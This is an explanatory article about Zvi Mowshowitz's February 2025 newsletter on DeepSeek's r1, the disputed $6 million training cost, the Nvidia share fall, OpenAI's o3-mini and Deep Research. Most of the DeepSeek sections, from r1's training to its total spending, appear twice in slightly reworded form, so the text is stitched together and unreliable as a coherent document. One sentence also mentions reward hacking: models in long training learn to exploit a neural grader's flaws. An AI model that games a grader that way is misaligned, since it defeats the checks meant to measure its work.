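# "AI #102: Made in America": Zvi Mowshowitz on the American response to DeepSeek, February 2025

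## DeepSeek's r1 and the dispute over its cost, January 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence. He has a degree in mathematics, once played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, and belongs to the rationalist community, whose writers and researchers took up the dangers of advanced AI early. His weekly newsletter quotes AI news, posts and papers at length and argues with them. *AI #102* came out on 6 February 2025, two and a half weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called r1 and ten days after American technology shares fell in response. In it, Mowshowitz argues that r1 was an excellent model but that American models had already overtaken it. He thought the alarm rested largely on a "highly misleading" figure of $6 million for an earlier DeepSeek model, and on a misunderstanding of how AI capabilities change over time. By then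 he had stopped relying on r1 himself and was taking his harder questions to OpenAI's o3-mini, which was less than a week old, and to a free Google model.

### What r1 is and how DeepSeek trained it

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading, spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released v3, a general language model, meaning a program trained first to predict text from an enormous body of writing and then to answer questions. It released r1, which it built on v3, on 20 January 2025.

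r1 is a reasoning model. An ordinary language model starts on its answer at once. A reasoning model first writes out its working, the chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check a step and go back. OpenAI had announced o1, the model against which everyone measured r1, only the previous September.

DeepSeek's engineers describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, and gave v3's base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A simple program rewarded an attempt for reaching the right answer (for code, for passing a set of tests) and for putting the working and the answer in their proper places. Nothing rewarded one way of reasoning over another. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt with the other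 attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. The engineers did not use a second neural network to judge answers to these problems, because they had found that a model in long training learns to exploit such a judge's flaws.

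During training, R1-Zero's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps. In one attempt printed in the paper, the model breaks off in the middle of an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again. The engineers present this as reasoning that emerged from reward alone. That is broadly fair, but the word "wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer. They credit that change with a jump in both length and accuracy, so it may also have contributed to the model's habit of going back over its work.

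R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For r1 proper, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then used reinforcement learning again, adding a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Next, it trained the model on some 800,000 worked examples, about a quarter of which were not reasoning tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

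### Why it impressed people

r1 was roughly as good as o1. The research group Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek quoted scores for both models, and o1 led on 6 of them; the count appears in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which adds that developers tend to publish the comparisons that flatter them. Mowshowitz's first verdict, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, was "a notch below o1".

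The bigger differences were in how people could access r1. Its weights are open, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, or sell access to it. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens (words or fragments of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, and DeepSeek's own app offered r1 for free. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to r1 being much more efficient. DeepSeek also showed users the model's whole chain of thought, which OpenAI kept hidden. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reported that some users got more from the reasoning than from the answer, and could see where the model had gone wrong and correct it.

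Mowshowitz passes on a further explanation from Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. She said most people were comparing r1 with the free version of ChatGPT, probably as they remembered it from some time before, rather than with the best models available. She compared this to ChatGPT's own launch, before which the underlying model had been free to try for months in an obscure part of OpenAI's website, and almost nobody outside the field had noticed. One test of the idea is Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which was released a month before r1 at a lower price and drew little public attention.

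### The market fall of 27 January

For a week after the release, the excitement was mostly confined to people who follow AI. On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's assistant became the top-rated app in Apple's App Store and technology shares fell, as Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.* reported. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, written during the day, reported that Nvidia, the maker of most AI chips, was down 11% and the Nasdaq index 2.5%. Nvidia closed 16.91% lower. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Debunking 10 Popular Myths About DeepSeek* put the loss at $600 billion of market value. Apple, which sells devices that could run such models and whose business did not depend on building the best one, rose 3.21%.

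DeepSeek told users the same day that a "large-scale malicious attack" had slowed its service, though Mowshowitz thought the cause might just be too many users. By 29 January, when Mowshowitz published *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had called r1 impressive for its price and promised to bring some releases forward. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas, but thought the reaction was overblown, especially about cost.

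Investors had learned nothing new on the 27th, since r1 had been out for a week and the cost figure for v3 for a month. The usual explanation for the fall was that cheaper training would shrink the demand for chips. According to Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought the shares had moved the wrong way, because laboratories buy more computing when each unit of it provides more capability. Rental prices for Nvidia's chips supported his view in the short run, rising in many regions after v3 and r1 appeared. There were better reasons to sell. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that traders might expect harsher limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, or might doubt that American laboratories could keep raising money against a free competitor. Both reasons could hold even if the headlines had misread the $6 million figure.

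### Where the $6 million comes from

The figure is a calculation about chips, and since 2022 American export controls have barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China. The H100, the leading chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, was banned from the start. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing power but slower links between chips, until the US government banned that too in 2023. The H20, which followed, has much less computing power than the H100 but more memory. It was the only one of the three that Nvidia could still sell in China in January 2025.

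DeepSeek trained v3 on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the hours that each stage took and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
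| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Some readers suspected DeepSeek of hiding a larger number. Epoch AI checked the main entry from the model's design and found it plausible. v3 is a mixture of experts: it has 671 billion parameters, but they are divided among many small sub-networks, and only 37 billion of them work on any one token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so

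6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

To do that much in 55 days, 2,048 H800s need to run at only about 23% of their top speed. Epoch AI considered this rate mediocre and wondered why the run had cost so much. Its explanation was that the sub-networks sat on different chips, which had to exchange data constantly over the H800's slowed links. DeepSeek's engineers put great effort into keeping the chips doing useful work during the delays.

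DeepSeek's v3 did take much less computing to train than other open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as v3, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's opinion that v3 looked stronger than Llama. Part of the reduction came from the field's ordinary progress. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year, and GPT-4o, the model v3 was usually compared with, dated from May 2024. This trend is what Mowshowitz means by capability curves. A model that matches the previous spring's best at a fraction of the cost is roughly what the trend predicts, and the surprise was who had built it.

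The $5.576 million figure is sound but narrow. DeepSeek's engineers say in the same paragraph that it leaves out their earlier research and their trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It covers only v3, not the work of turning v3 into r1. It also leaves out the cost of an early r1-type model whose output was used in v3's post-training. Mowshowitz pointed out on 29 January that DeepSeek had trained v3 on a cluster it owned rather than rented, and had tuned at length. Anyone who wanted to do the same, he noted, would have to assemble such a cluster and hire people to run it. At the $25,000 then quoted for an H100, 2,048 comparable chips would cost about $51 million, not counting servers and cables.

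### What DeepSeek spent in all

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, described the $6 million as a marginal cost, the price of one more training run for a company that already has the data centre, the staff and the method. Confusing it with capital cost, he wrote, is like comparing the cost of treating one patient in China with the cost of building a hospital in America. He estimated that the final run usually costs about 1% of the capital spent on developing a model. Mowshowitz liked the hospital comparison but thought its ratio was too large. As an example of the error, he cited a *New York Times* opinion piece by Zeynep Tufekci that compared v3's $6 million with the $100 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

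Later evidence supports the direction of Wildeford's claim, though not the 1% figure. The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their research spending in January 2026, before going public. Epoch AI compared this spending with the likely cost of their released models and found that final training runs made up a minority of the computing budget at both companies.

Most people that week relied on SemiAnalysis for estimates of DeepSeek's total computing resources. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, and warned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s, as some had assumed. By their count, about 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s, so most of the rest would be H20s, and DeepSeek had more H20s on order. DeepSeek shared all of these chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. Mowshowitz,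 quoting partly from a stock-market account's summary, gives SemiAnalysis's cost estimates as $1.3 billion for servers and $715 million for operating them. The report now gives about $1.6 billion and $944 million. Patel and colleagues were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

These are an outside firm's estimates. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator who follows DeepSeek closely and thought its efficiency might mean that the export controls had already failed, called the server figure disputed and held that DeepSeek's total spending to date could plausibly be less than $200 million. Mowshowitz could not see how SemiAnalysis could be wrong by so much, given its record on such questions. Part of the gap may come from accounting. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of the older A100 chips in 2021, before DeepSeek existed, and DeepSeek's spending will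 look far lower if shared chips are charged to the fund instead of the laboratory. It is not clear that this would explain a difference of several hundred million dollars, and SemiAnalysis seems to me the better guide to the resources available to DeepSeek.

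## DeepSeek's r1 and the dispute over its cost, January 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a member of the rationalist community, whose writers and researchers took up the dangers of advanced AI early. His weekly newsletter quotes AI news, posts and papers at length and argues with them. *AI #102* came out on 6 February 2025, two and a half weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called r1 and ten days after American technology shares fell in response. In it, Mowshowitz argues that r1 was an excellent model but that American models had already overtaken it. He thought the alarm rested largely on a "highly misleading" cost figure of $6 million for an earlier DeepSeek model, and on a misunderstanding of how AI capabilities move over time. He had by then stopped relying on r1 and was taking his harder questions to OpenAI's o3-mini, released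 less than a week earlier, and to a free Google model.

### What r1 is and how DeepSeek trained it

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading, spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released v3, a general language model, which is a program trained to predict text using an enormous body of writing and then to answer questions. It released r1, which it built on v3, on 20 January 2025.

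r1 is a reasoning model. An ordinary language model starts on its answer at once. A reasoning model first writes out its working, the chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check a step and go back. OpenAI had announced o1, the model against which most people measured r1, only the previous September.

DeepSeek's engineers describe their method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, and gave v3's base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A simple program rewarded an attempt for reaching the right answer (for code, for passing a set of tests) and for putting the working and the answer in their proper places. Nothing rewarded one way of reasoning over another. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt with the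 others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. The engineers did not use a second neural network to grade answers to these problems, because they had found that a model in long training learns to exploit such a grader's flaws.

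R1-Zero's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its working also grew longer, and it began to return to earlier steps. The paper prints one attempt in which the model stops in the middle of an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again. The engineers present this as reasoning that emerged from reward alone, which is broadly fair. But the word "wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer. They credit that change with a jump in both length and accuracy, and it may also have contributed to the model's habit of rethinking its steps.

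R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make r1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. A second round of reinforcement learning added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek then trained the model on roughly 800,000 worked examples, about a quarter of which were not reasoning tasks, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

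### Why it impressed people

r1 was roughly as good as o1. The research group Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek quoted scores for both models, and o1 led on 6 of them; the count appears in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, with the caution that developers tend to publish scores that flatter their own models. Mowshowitz's first verdict, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, was "a notch below o1".

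The bigger differences between r1 and o1 were in how people could use them. r1 has open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, or sell access to it. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also offered r1 free in its own app. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's profit margin, but did not rule out that r1 was also more efficient. DeepSeek showed users the whole chain of thought, which OpenAI did not. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reported that some users got more from the reasoning than from the answer, and could see where the model had gone wrong and correct it.

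Mowshowitz passes on a further explanation from Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. Most people were comparing r1 with the free version of ChatGPT, probably as they remembered it from some time before, rather than with the best models available. Piper compared this to ChatGPT's own launch. The model underneath it had been free to try for months in an obscure part of OpenAI's website, and almost nobody outside the field had noticed. Google's experience fits this explanation. It had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before r1. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, judged Google's model about as good as r1 and observed that it had received none of the hype.

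### The market fall of 27 January

For a week after the release, the excitement stayed mostly among people who follow AI. Then, on Monday 27 January, Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S* reported that DeepSeek's assistant had become the top-rated app in Apple's App Store and that technology shares had fallen. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, written during the day, reported that Nvidia, the maker of most AI chips, was down 11% and the Nasdaq index was down 2.5%. Nvidia closed 16.91% lower, a loss that The Algorithmic Bridge's *Debunking 10 Popular Myths About DeepSeek* put at $600 billion. Apple, whose business does not depend on building the best models, rose 3.21%.

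DeepSeek announced the same day that a "large-scale malicious attack" had slowed its service, though Mowshowitz thought a rush of users might be enough to explain the slowdown. By 29 January, when he published *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had called r1 impressive for its price and promised to bring some releases forward. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas, but thought the reaction was overblown, especially about cost.

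Little about the technology was new on January 27, since r1 had been out for a week and the cost figure for v3 for a month. The common explanation for the fall in share prices was that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. According to Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought the shares had moved the wrong way, because laboratories buy more computing when each unit yields more capability. Chip rental prices supported his view in the short run, since SemiAnalysis found them rising after v3 and r1 appeared. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested two better reasons to sell, neither of which depends on what v3 cost to train. Traders might expect stricter limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, or might doubt that American laboratories could keep raising money against a free competitor.

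### Where the $6 million comes from

The cost figure comes from a calculation about chips. Since 2022, American export controls have restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, including the H100, the leading chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing power as the H100 but slower links between chips, until the US government banned its sale there in 2023. The later H20 has much less computing power than the H100 but more memory, and was the only one of the three that Nvidia could still sell in China in January 2025.

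DeepSeek trained v3 on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the hours that each stage took and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
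| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Some readers suspected DeepSeek of hiding a larger number. Epoch AI checked the main entry against the model's design and found it plausible. v3 is a mixture of experts: it has 671 billion parameters, most of them in small sub-networks, and only 37 billion work on any one token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so

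6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

To do that much in 55 days, 2,048 H800s need to run at only about 23% of their top speed. Epoch AI considered this rate unspectacular and was more puzzled by why the run had cost so much. Its explanation was that the sub-networks sat on different chips, which had to exchange data constantly over the H800's slower links. DeepSeek's engineers put great effort into keeping the chips computing during these transfers.

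DeepSeek's v3 took much less computing to train than other open models. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as v3, and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's opinion that v3 looked the stronger of the two. Part of this saving came from the field's ordinary rate of progress. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year, and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model often compared with v3, dated from May 2024. This is what Mowshowitz means about capabilities moving over time. A model that matched the best of spring 2024 at a fraction of the cost was roughly in line with that trend, and the surprise was that DeepSeek had built it.

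The $5.576 million is a sound figure for training v3 on rented chips, but it covers little else. DeepSeek's engineers state beside the table that it leaves out their earlier research and their trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of turning v3 into r1, and the cost of an early r1-type model whose output was used in v3's post-training. Mowshowitz pointed out on 29 January that DeepSeek had trained v3 on its own, heavily tuned cluster rather than a rented one, and that anyone who wanted to do the same would have to assemble the cluster and hire the engineers. At $25,000 each, a price then current for an H100, 2,048 comparable chips would cost about $51 million, not including servers and cables.

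### What DeepSeek spent in all

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, described the $6 million as a marginal cost, what one more training run costs a company that already has the data centre, staff and method. He likened confusing this with the full cost of development to comparing the cost of treating one patient in China with that of building a hospital in America. He estimated that the final run usually costs about 1% of the capital spent on developing a model. Mowshowitz liked the comparison, though he thought the hospital exaggerated the ratio. He found the same error in a *New York Times* opinion piece by Zeynep Tufekci, which compared v3's $6 million with $100 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

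Later evidence supports the direction of Wildeford's claim, but not the 1% figure. The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing in January 2026, as they prepared to go public, and Epoch AI compared it with the likely cost of their released models. Final training runs made up a minority of the spending at both companies.

Most people that week relied on SemiAnalysis for DeepSeek's own total. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, but warned that these were not all H100s. They put the count at about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which implies that the rest were H20s, and DeepSeek had more H20s on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. Mowshowitz, quoting partly from a stock-market account's summary, gives SemiAnalysis's cost estimates as $1.3 billion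 for servers and $715 million for operating them. The SemiAnalysis report now gives about $1.6 billion and $944 million. SemiAnalysis is more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator who admired DeepSeek's efficiency enough to suggest that the export controls might already have failed, called the server figure disputed and argued that DeepSeek's total spending to date could plausibly be less than $200 million. Mowshowitz could not see how SemiAnalysis could be wrong by so much, given its record on such questions. Part of the gap may come from how each estimate treats chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, which bought 10,000 of the older A100s in 2021, before DeepSeek existed. Assigning shared chips to High-Flyer makes DeepSeek's spending look much lower. But the chips DeepSeek could use matter more than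 who paid for them when judging what it could build next, and SemiAnalysis had the more detailed case about the chips. Even the $200 million ceiling is about 35 times the headline number.

### What DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025

In January, nobody outside DeepSeek knew how much it had cost to turn v3 into r1. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, based on roughly 8,000 training steps, 1,024 problems per step, 64 attempts per problem and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt. The numbers of problems and attempts were guesses from DeepSeek's earlier work, and the estimate left out experiments and salaries. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had withheld the figure because it would reveal that the company had more chips than its account implied. They also thought that producing the artificial training data for r1 must have taken a lot of computing.

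On 17 September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the r1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement gives the cost at the same assumed $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours, the training data 5,000 and r1 itself 41,000, a total of 147,000 hours, or $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million for v3. The final runs behind r1 cost about $5.9 million in total, so the headline figure is nearly right for r1 too, again counting only the final runs.

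Epoch AI's estimate was therefore more than three times too high, and it was that close partly by luck. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports 32 problems per training step and 16 attempts at each, so R1-Zero's whole training used about a hundredth of the attempts Epoch AI had assumed in its estimate. Yet that phase cost a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for it. Even if the attempts were longer than Epoch AI supposed, the chips must have run far less efficiently than in v3's pre-training. Epoch AI had overestimated both the number of attempts and the chips' efficiency, and the two errors largely cancelled. The disclosure counts against SemiAnalysis on the training data, which DeepSeek says cost $10,000 to make.

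Patel and colleagues had also suspected that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models, in which case OpenAI would have borne part of the true cost. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that r1 was not trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that v3's training data included web pages containing answers from those models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method worked without such examples.

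The new figures again omit the earlier research, including trials of the method on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s. They also do little to settle the dispute over the company's total spending, because r1's final training used only 512 chips for less than twelve days. A laboratory with 2,048 H800s could have done that as easily as one with 50,000 Hopper chips.

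## What o3-mini and Deep Research could do, 31 January to 6 February 2025

On Friday 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released r1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model that competed directly with r1 on price and ability. On Sunday 2 February, OpenAI added Deep Research, an agent that browses the web for up to half an hour and writes a long report with citations. Deep Research was new to most people who tried it, and they disagreed about how far to trust it.

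### o3-mini at three levels of effort

A reasoning model usually does better when it works for longer. o3-mini has low, medium and high effort settings, which let the user trade speed for accuracy. OpenAI (2025) set the model to medium in ChatGPT and let paying subscribers choose high. Mowshowitz's *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA* lists the scores from the launch charts beside those of o1:

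| Test | Low | Medium | High | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60% | 76.9% | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science questions) | 70.6% | 76.8% | 79.7% | 78% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1831 | 2036 | 2130 | 1891 |

Effort mattered most in mathematics, where going from low to high added 27 points. OpenAI described o3-mini at medium effort as matching o1 in mathematics, coding and science. It was more than six points behind o1 in mathematics but ahead in programming, where the difference in ratings predicts that it would beat o1 about 70% of the time. The written descriptions attached to OpenAI's charts give lower scores for high effort, including 83.6% on the AIME, which would put o3-mini level with o1. These descriptions are probably wrong, because The Decoder and Mowshowitz took the same figure from one of the coding charts, and that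 chart's description gives a different one.

Outside tests were less favorable. Håvard Ihle, who runs a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, found o3-mini level with r1 and a little behind o1 when each model could revise its code over five rounds. On first attempts o3-mini led clearly, because only 8% of its programs failed to run, against 16% of o1's. Ihle guessed that o1 was more intelligent and o3-mini more consistent. In OpenAI's own tests, o3-mini solved 93% of the coding questions from the company's interviews for research engineers, but it completed none of a set of real code changes by OpenAI's engineers, where o1 completed 12%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's explanation was that o3-mini kept calling commands that did not exist and ignored the Python tools available to it.

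o3-mini cost $1.10 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output, 93% less than o1. An answer of 10,000 output tokens, counting the chain of thought, therefore cost 60 cents on o1, 4.4 cents on o3-mini and 2.2 cents on r1 at DeepSeek's own price. r1 was still half the price of o3-mini, but few people would choose a model to save two cents. Sully, a developer whom *AI #102* quotes, could not find an American company selling access to r1 at a decent price, and for him o3-mini was both better and cheaper.

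OpenAI also gave free ChatGPT users access to o3-mini, the first reasoning model it had offered them. If Kelsey Piper was right that r1 impressed people largely because they compared it with the free ChatGPT, this removed much of r1's advantage.

### Whether r1 hastened the releases

r1 certainly changed how much of the model's reasoning OpenAI was willing to show. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit after the launch, its staff promised a more detailed view of the chain of thought and credited r1 with persuading them. o3-mini already showed more than o1 had. Their remaining worry was that competitors would train models on the text. In the same session Altman said that on open weights OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". Mowshowitz called this answer catastrophically bad, because he thought that opening the company's leading models would be dangerous and would ruin its business,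 and that campaigners would quote the phrase for years.

The evidence that DeepSeek affected the timing of o3-mini's release is weaker. OpenAI had previewed the model in December 2024 and planned to release it around the end of January, so it arrived on schedule. The Decoder wrote that the low price was probably a response to DeepSeek, while OpenAI presented it as part of a 95% fall in its prices per token since GPT-4.

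Deep Research had also been in development for a long time. Isa Fulford, who co-led the project, had been using the model for months, and said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that work began about a year before the launch. OpenAI may still have launched it earlier because of r1. Altman had just promised to bring some releases forward, and Deep Research came out only on the web, only for subscribers paying $200 a month, and without the images and charts that OpenAI planned to add within weeks. Mowshowitz had the impression that OpenAI had rushed it out to change the conversation, though he stressed that nobody had confirmed this.

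### How Deep Research works

Deep Research runs on an early version of o3, the full-sized model in o3-mini's family. OpenAI trained it further by reinforcement learning, as it had trained o1, but on tasks that require a web browser. According to OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025), the model learned to search, click, scroll and read files, to run Python code for calculations and graphs, and to combine information from many websites. Some of the tasks had answers that a program could check, as did the problems DeepSeek used to train r1.

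Josh Tobin, the project's other leader, contrasted this with the usual way of building an agent, in which developers chart the steps by hand and call a language model at some of them. The result works as a prototype, but it breaks in situations the chart doesn't cover, and the model hasn't been trained to make the decisions it faces there. Deep Research works without a chart. It searches in the middle of its chain of thought, reads what it finds and then decides what to look for next. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, saw this as the breakthrough, because earlier agents got distracted and stopped making progress.

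Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* describes one search in detail. A retired architect asked for a building-code checklist for a large educational building. The model found the code publisher's website, hit a paywall, and reasoned that a state's website might be a good alternative. It then found a summary of the standards from Arkansas's education department, a list of required plumbing fixtures from a county in Nevada, and a document on recent code changes from a city in Washington. After 28 minutes and 21 sources, it delivered a 15,000-word checklist. The architect thought the checklist was as good as an experienced professional's work and would have taken a person six to eight hours or more.

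In December 2024, Google had released a product also called Deep Research, which gathers its sources before it starts writing. Its searches do build on one another, so it differs less from OpenAI's than some accounts suggested. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* points out that Google was using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model. So any comparison of the two products is partly a comparison of o3 with an older kind of model.

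### The score on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that the new agent scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for o1, 9.4% for r1 and 13.0% for o3-mini at high effort. The r1 and o3-mini scores cover only the questions without images. Ten days earlier, when the journalist Kevin Roose wrote about the exam, the best score was 8.3%.

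Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for discounting the jump because the exam's makers had chosen questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. That selection lowered those models' scores, so a newer model of equal ability that makes different mistakes will score higher. Mowshowitz added that Deep Research could browse the web and run code while the other models could not, though he still thought the jump was large.

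o3-mini gives a rough check on Shlegeris's point. It also came out after the exam, and scored 13.0% without tools, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain most of the distance to 26.6%. The rest must come from a bigger model, the training on research tasks and the tools, and the published scores do not separate them.

The gain was smaller on GAIA, a test of practical questions that require browsing and other tools. Deep Research averaged 67.4% on a single attempt, and OpenAI gave the previous record as 63.6%. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review pointed out that another agent had already reached 70.3% on 29 January.

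### What users found

The best evidence from users is a small blind test by Understanding AI. Nineteen of its readers, including an antitrust lawyer, a mechanical engineer and a medical researcher, each sent in a hard question from their own field and received one report from OpenAI's product and one from Google's. Sixteen preferred OpenAI's. Seven rated OpenAI's report at or near the level of an experienced professional, and most thought a person would need at least ten hours to write a comparable one. A few noticed that the reports missed recent events, such as Donald Trump's election.

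Some academics were just as impressed. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, planned to teach from Deep Research's explanation of David Ricardo's economics rather than from human sources, and wrote that it did not seem to make errors. His one complaint was that it lacked originality. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, asked for a paper on the American tariff of 1890 in light of modern trade theory and said he had refereed worse papers. When he asked for a paper with new theory, he got a slight extension of an existing model, which fell far short of a novel result.

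Peter Wildeford, whose account of DeepSeek's costs Mowshowitz had praised, estimated that Deep Research did one to two hours of preliminary desk research in about ten minutes, but said it would not replace even a research assistant at his institute. Another user tried it on a complex subfield he knew well. He judged about 90% of the report a coherent summary and 10% complete nonsense, which a non-expert could not have told from the rest.

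Poor sources probably explain some of the nonsense. Steve Sokolowski gave Deep Research the complaint from his own lawsuit and asked it to argue the other side. Its weak arguments came from Reddit and simplified articles that lawyers publish to attract clients, while the arguments it based on court decisions seemed likely to stand up before a judge.

Casey Newton of Platformer had Deep Research write about itself, and it wrongly reported that Google had released its version after OpenAI's. He concluded that the tool is most useful to people who already know the subject. Wildeford thought it was best for getting to know the basics of a new subject. A newcomer may well save more time, but Newton's advice is safer because a newcomer is least able to find the 10% that is false.

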